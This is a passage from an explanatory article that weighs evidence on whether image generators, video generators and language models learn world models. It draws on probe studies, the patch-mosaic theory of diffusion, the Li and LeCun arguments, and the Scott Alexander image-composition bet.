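| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 94.4% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |

LTX-Video beats both versions of V-JEPA on both benchmarks with the linear probe, but comes last with the attentive probe. On IntPhys 2, switching from the linear to the attentive probe moves VideoMAE from last to first. Neither probe is the correct one. The linear probe measures how much information about plausibility is already in a simple form in the network's representations, while the attentive probe can do some of the processing needed to extract that information.

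To check that the stronger probe wasn't just memorising, Punzo and colleagues trained it on shuffled labels. Its score for LTX-Video on IntPhys 2 fell from 43.1% to 9.8% in the run they used for the check. They also shuffled the frames of the test videos, which greatly reduced the scores on MVP but didn't change the score of a newer version of V-JEPA on IntPhys 2. The probe for that model must have relied on cues that don't depend on the order of events, which makes it a poor measure of physical understanding. The IntPhys 2 results also rest on only 51 test scenes, so each scene is worth about two percentage points.

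### Pixels or abstract representations

These results weaken the claim that only models that predict abstract representations learn physics, a stronger version of Yann LeCun's argument that predicting pixels wastes capacity. Evidence for the claim came from tests of surprise, which check whether a model makes larger prediction errors when a video shows an impossible event. V-JEPA predicts the representation of a hidden part of a video, and its error is the distance between that prediction and the actual representation. In a 2025 study by Garrido and colleagues, which Ghorbani summarises, models of this kind passed such tests, while a model that predicted pixels stayed closer to chance.

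The probes show that networks trained on pixels or on denoising also carry information about plausibility. The clearest case is VideoMAE, which is trained to fill in missing pixels and had the highest attentive score on IntPhys 2. These results make it hard to argue that a network needs an abstract training target to learn this information.

A narrower version of the claim still holds. V-JEPA's surprise measure comes from its own predictions and needs no labelled examples of impossible events, whereas the probes on video generators were trained on such labels. The surprise test is therefore stronger evidence that the network can predict. Abstract prediction may also be more efficient. Of the three generators that Esmati and colleagues tested, information about plausibility was easiest to read from the one with the narrowest layers. They suggest that wider networks devote more of their capacity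 to texture, which would fit LeCun's argument, but three networks that differ in many other ways are weak evidence.

V-JEPA 2 also doesn't appear to contain anything like a physics engine, which would store a ball's speed and direction and use them to work out where the ball goes next and whether an observed movement is possible. Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 represents speed in its earliest layers but direction only about a third of the way through, at the same depth where impossible events become detectable. Information about direction and information about plausibility nevertheless occupy almost entirely separate parts of the activation space, so the network doesn't seem to use its representation of direction to detect impossible events. Both depend on the same attention components. Suppressing local processing in these components impaired the network's performance on physics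 and the order of events, but hardly affected its recognition of objects in still images.

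## The arguments over how close current systems are

People who accept the same experimental results still disagree about whether current systems are close to having a world model. Much of the public debate consists of four arguments. Two are that the systems already have a world model or will develop one as they get larger, and the other two are that something essential is missing.

### Are rules shorter than a list of cases?

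The first argument is common among researchers who believe that image generators contain something like a 3D scene:

1. An image generator has to predict what photographs of an enormous range of places look like.
2. Its network is far too small to store those photographs one by one.
3. The rules of geometry describe the photographs much more briefly than a list of cases would.
4. Training favours short descriptions that fit the data.
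5. Therefore, a network that predicts images well has learned geometry.

In one online exchange, a researcher defended the fourth premise by comparing training to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program able to reproduce the data. It gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L), so a program ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight. The researcher conceded that there was no very concrete evidence that generators build a scene internally and then render it. The other participant had expected a collection of makeshift tricks, with results resembling photographs pasted together.

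In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that larger networks trained on more tasks have fewer good solutions and tend to find the simplest, so different networks should converge on one statistical model of reality. They found that better language models represented captions in ways more similar to how vision models represented the matching pictures. But the similarity, measured as the share of nearest neighbours that two networks have in common, reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1.

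Later studies disagree on how to interpret such scores. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that bigger networks automatically get higher similarity scores. After they corrected for this, most of the overall agreement disappeared, but networks still agreed on which items were close neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction itself can remove overall agreement, so the question remains open.

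Whether the Platonic representation hypothesis is right matters less for 3D scenes than its name suggests. Two networks can both represent a photograph of a kitchen as similar to photographs of other kitchens without representing how deep the room is. The mathematical argument by Huh and colleagues also assumes that each observation corresponds to exactly one event in the world. They acknowledge that the argument doesn't strictly hold when observations lose information, and a photograph loses information about depth.

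The best evidence for the pile of tricks comes from Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. They start from an odd fact about the training objective. A network that removed noise perfectly, given a finite set of training images, could only reproduce those images, so anything new must come from falling short of the objective. Kamb and Ganguli assumed two limits. Each pixel's update depends only on a small patch around it, and the network treats patches the same way wherever they are. Under these limits, the best possible denoiser compares the noisy patch q with every patch p in the training images and gives each a weight

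W(p) ∝ exp(−‖q − √ᾱₜ · p‖² / 2(1 − ᾱₜ)),

where ᾱₜ is the noise schedule introduced earlier. It then moves the central pixel towards the weighted average of the patches' central pixels.

The result is a mosaic of training patches that fit their neighbours. If the only training images are one all black and one all white, a 3 by 3 patch size allows a huge number of new black-and-white patterns. The theory contains nothing about objects or depth, but it predicted the images that small trained networks produced from the same starting noise, with a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best network on each of four datasets. It also reproduced trousers with three legs. In the last steps each pixel depends on an area less than about five pixels wide, so the number of legs elsewhere in the picture can't affect it.

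This undermines the third premise, because a list of local cases can also be short. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels, but only 2⁹ = 512 possible 3 by 3 patches. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) makes the same point for diffusion models that use a fixed set of pixel values.

The reply is that large generators can go beyond patches because they use attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other. On a small network with attention, the patch theory's median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a theory of pure memorisation. Kamb and Ganguli observed that attention often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic of patches. The interventions on depth in Stable Diffusion are also hard to explain with patches alone. A large generator may well combine rough geometry with many local tricks, since a slightly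 misplaced shadow adds very little to the training loss. The argument from brevity therefore supports the idea that generators represent some geometry, but not a complete scene.

### Is language the wrong medium?

Fei-Fei Li, who founded World Labs, and Yann LeCun both argue that language models can't be enough. Their shared argument goes roughly like this:

1. The physical world is continuous and three-dimensional, while text is a one-dimensional string of symbols.
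2. A model trained to predict text learns the structure of text, and people never write down most of what they know about space.
3. Therefore, language models need another kind of model beside them or in their place.

In an essay dated 3 June 2026, Li and World Labs wrote that language models command concepts and reasoning, but that "the physical world, virtual or real, runs on a different substrate." In an interview broadcast on 21 October, Li said that intelligence began with the first animals that could sense light, not with language. 虎嗅网's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), which carries the interview in Chinese, reports that AMD is paying about $8.2 billion in shares for World Labs and that Li will become AMD's chief scientist.

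LeCun goes further. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI. He told an audience in Seoul on 12 October that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). As evidence, he said that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. On 30 November, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported his view that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. Li and LeCun both have a commercial stake in this conclusion, which is a reason to check it against results.

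Scenes built by coding agents are a good test of the first premise, and they count against it. A scene file is a one-dimensional string of symbols, yet it specifies a three-dimensional room exactly. GPT-6 Astra met every requirement on 42% of its Blender tasks by writing such strings. Li's company, World Labs, made part of the case for this method when it compared 3D formats to program code. LeCun accepts that language models do well at programming, and building a scene in Blender is largely programming.

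The second premise is also weaker than it looks. Huh and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models trained only on text wrote code to draw pictures, and another network trained only on those pictures learned decent visual representations. Text must therefore contain a fair amount of information about how things look.

Li and LeCun could reply that the agents owe much of their success to other software, such as Blender. The agents also do worst at arranging objects and reading pictures, as Li and LeCun would expect. These points are fair, but current agents accept images, so a claim about text-only training doesn't settle what they can do. LeCun's argument is much stronger for driving, his own example, than for furnishing a static room, because driving requires fast action in a changing world, with no time to write a program, render the result and revise it.

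### Will video generators become simulators as they grow?

1. To predict varied videos well, a network has to keep track of objects, the camera, and causes and effects.
2. Larger networks trained on more video predict better.
3. Beyond some point, the only way to predict better is to simulate what is happening.
4. Therefore, video generators will become simulators of the world as they scale.

When OpenAI presented Sora in February 2024, it called scaling video generators a promising path towards general-purpose simulators of the physical world. It said that some 3D consistency, and objects that persisted while hidden, had emerged from scale without any built-in notion of 3D. It also admitted that Sora got simple interactions such as glass shattering wrong.

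Few people now defend the claim in such a pure form. Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that scale is sufficient for convergence but not necessarily efficient. In their June 2026 essay, Li and World Labs accept part of the idea, writing that "the same underlying knowledge of how the world works" lies beneath rendering, simulation and planning. A model that can draw a cup from any angle should in principle be able to predict what happens when someone pushes the cup. But they don't expect today's video generators to gain that ability by producing better pictures. They write that a renderer "produces what a viewer would see, not what is."

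That sentence points to a problem with the third premise. The training loss counts only visible pixels, so it rewards memory of hidden things only when they come back into view. Suppose the camera turns away from a table and returns in one training clip out of a hundred, and the table fills 2% of the picture. Then at most 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% of the pixels in training depend on remembering the table. A network could get much better at the other 99.98% before it learned to remember the table. LeCun objects to predicting pixels at all. He called it a false problem in a talk at a computer vision conference in September 2026, according to the title of 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

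Defenders can answer that developers can change the training videos. Longer clips, cameras that return to earlier views and records of the user's actions would all make memory more useful. Probes have also found information about physical plausibility in networks trained on pixels. This answer is reasonable, but it changes the original claim, because much of the credit would then go to better data and a memory for old frames instead of scale. In the controlled experiment with simulated balls, larger networks and more data didn't fix the errors outside the training range.

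### How many errors would a partial model make?

The fourth argument starts from failures:

1. A system with a model of the scene would use it to avoid contradictions.
2. Generators still produce contradictions, such as shadows from two different suns or people with three arms, after years of improvement.
3. Therefore, they have no such model.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, is the best-known person to argue from the systems' failures, though his conclusion is usually more careful than this one. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), he asked GPT-4o for five figures standing on a stage in a set order: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child holding a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear two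 heads and the bicycle one wheel. Marcus concluded that the system was far from robust and blamed limitations inherent in language models.

The first premise depends on a model of the scene being either complete or absent. A generator could instead have a partial model and get each requirement right 90% of the time. Marcus's prompt contains about 15 requirements, counting the five characters, their order and their odd features. If errors were independent, the whole picture would be right in 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 21% of attempts, and four failures in a row would happen about 40% of the time. His result is therefore compatible with a system that gets most of the scene right.

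The strength of a single error as evidence depends on how often each kind of system makes one. Suppose a picture has 20 spatial relations, and a partial model gets each right 95% of the time while a collection of tricks manages 86%. The partial model then draws a flawless picture 36% of the time, and the tricks do so 5% of the time. A picture with an error is only about 1.5 times as likely (95/64) to come from the tricks, which is weak evidence. A flawless picture is about seven times as likely to come from the partial model. With these invented numbers, we can learn little from examples of failures unless we also know how many pictures had no errors.

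Marcus could fairly reply that the errors aren't random. In his example, they all moved towards the ordinary case, with two arms instead of one and a wheel on the bicycle. A system that understood the request but was clumsy should sometimes err in the other direction. This pattern is better evidence than the number of errors, and it suggests that familiar images override the prompt. But it is evidence about how the generator combines a request with its learned tendencies, and a generator with that weakness could still place every shadow correctly.

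### The wager on image composition

One disagreement of this kind led to a bet with a deadline. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander complained that DALL·E 2 couldn't combine the parts of a prompt correctly, and guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of the problem. A commenter called Vitor objected that the failures came from tasks "requiring an actual internal world model", which such systems lacked. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, the best available image model would receive five prompts, which asked for:

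- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a key-carrying raven on her shoulder
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting
- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail, as digital art
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick, as a 3D render
- a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, as pixel art

The model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would judge any dispute.

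Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed with the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had used robots, which Vitor later said they had never agreed on. The data-labelling company Surge AI had its raters check the pictures, and they accepted only the cat. The bell looked more like a globe, the robot didn't look much like a farmer, and the ball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim.

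Forecasters were too optimistic as well. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows that the community gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Edwin Chen, the head of Surge AI, during 2023, but none did. Near the end of 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four passes, while Alexander gave the same model three.

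| Date | Model | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 0 (Alexander) |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (Alexander), 1 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | 2 (Surge AI) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 4 (forum post), 3 (Alexander) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 (Alexander) |

Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won, although he allowed the ball to count as red because the whole picture was tinted yellow. Vitor conceded having been slightly too pessimistic about progress, but thought that the prompts had been a little too easy, that a two-year deadline would have reversed the result, and that composition remained one of the main weaknesses of such systems.

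The terms were generous. If a model gets a prompt right in a fraction p of its images, the chance that at least one of ten is right is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. This equals one half when p is only 6.7%, so a model that got 93% of its images wrong would have had an even chance of winning. GPT-4o did much better than the terms required. Alexander reports that it produced all five winning pictures on the first try, which a model with a 50% success rate would do about 3% of the time.

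Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered composition. He pointed out that the prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data. Alexander replied that models did about as well on new prompts of similar difficulty. Marcus's own test partly supports Alexander, since GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top of it. But Alexander found that GPT-4o failed on a longer prompt about a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven. Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

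The bet is good evidence against the belief that image generators would stay stuck on simple combinations. It is weaker evidence for scaling, because GPT-4o has a different design from DALL·E and isn't just a larger version of it. It provides very little evidence about 3D understanding. None of the prompts requires a second view, a measured distance or a correct shadow, and flat pixel art can show a raven on a shoulder. Chen had already asked in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, "how well does it really measure image understanding?" GPT-4o passed all five prompts, but in the GenSpace tests it did no better than chance when a position depended on another object's point of view.

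Vitor had said that drawing such scenes takes an internal world model. Once GPT-4o drew them, one could conclude either that it has a world model or that the task never required one. The bet's outcome couldn't settle which was right, because its terms never mentioned world models.

### Facts and definitions

Some of these disagreements would end with the right measurement, while others would continue even if everyone agreed on every measurement.

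| Question | Kind of dispute | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Are large image generators mosaics of patches? | Fact | A patch theory that predicts their pictures, or fails to |
| Does scale alone teach video generators to track hidden events? | Fact | Tests of one design at several sizes, trained on the same videos |
| Will simple prompts still defeat image generators at the end of 2027? | Mostly fact | New prompts, with rules for grading agreed in advance |
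| Is an internal depth map a world model? | Meaning | A choice of definition |
| Does a coding agent's scene file count as part of its world model? | Meaning | A decision about where the system ends |
| Is very good pattern matching the same as understanding? | Meaning | Possibly nothing |

The dispute over depth maps mixes a disagreement about definitions with one about facts. Li and World Labs deny that renderers have an explicit understanding of 3D structure, while the researcher in the online exchange pointed to strong representations of depth in image generators. Both sides can be right if "explicit" means a state that other programs can read. They disagree about facts only if World Labs also means that nothing inside the network represents depth, and the probes and interventions on Stable Diffusion are evidence against that.

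Alexander's position is also partly a definition. He thinks that "you just move from matching shallow patterns to deeper patterns", and that people call the result real understanding once the patterns are as deep as those humans can match. On that view, each success brings a system closer to understanding. Marcus asks an empirical question, whether a success will carry over to unpublished cases. The two could agree on whether a system succeeds at every prompt ever written and still use the word "understanding" differently.
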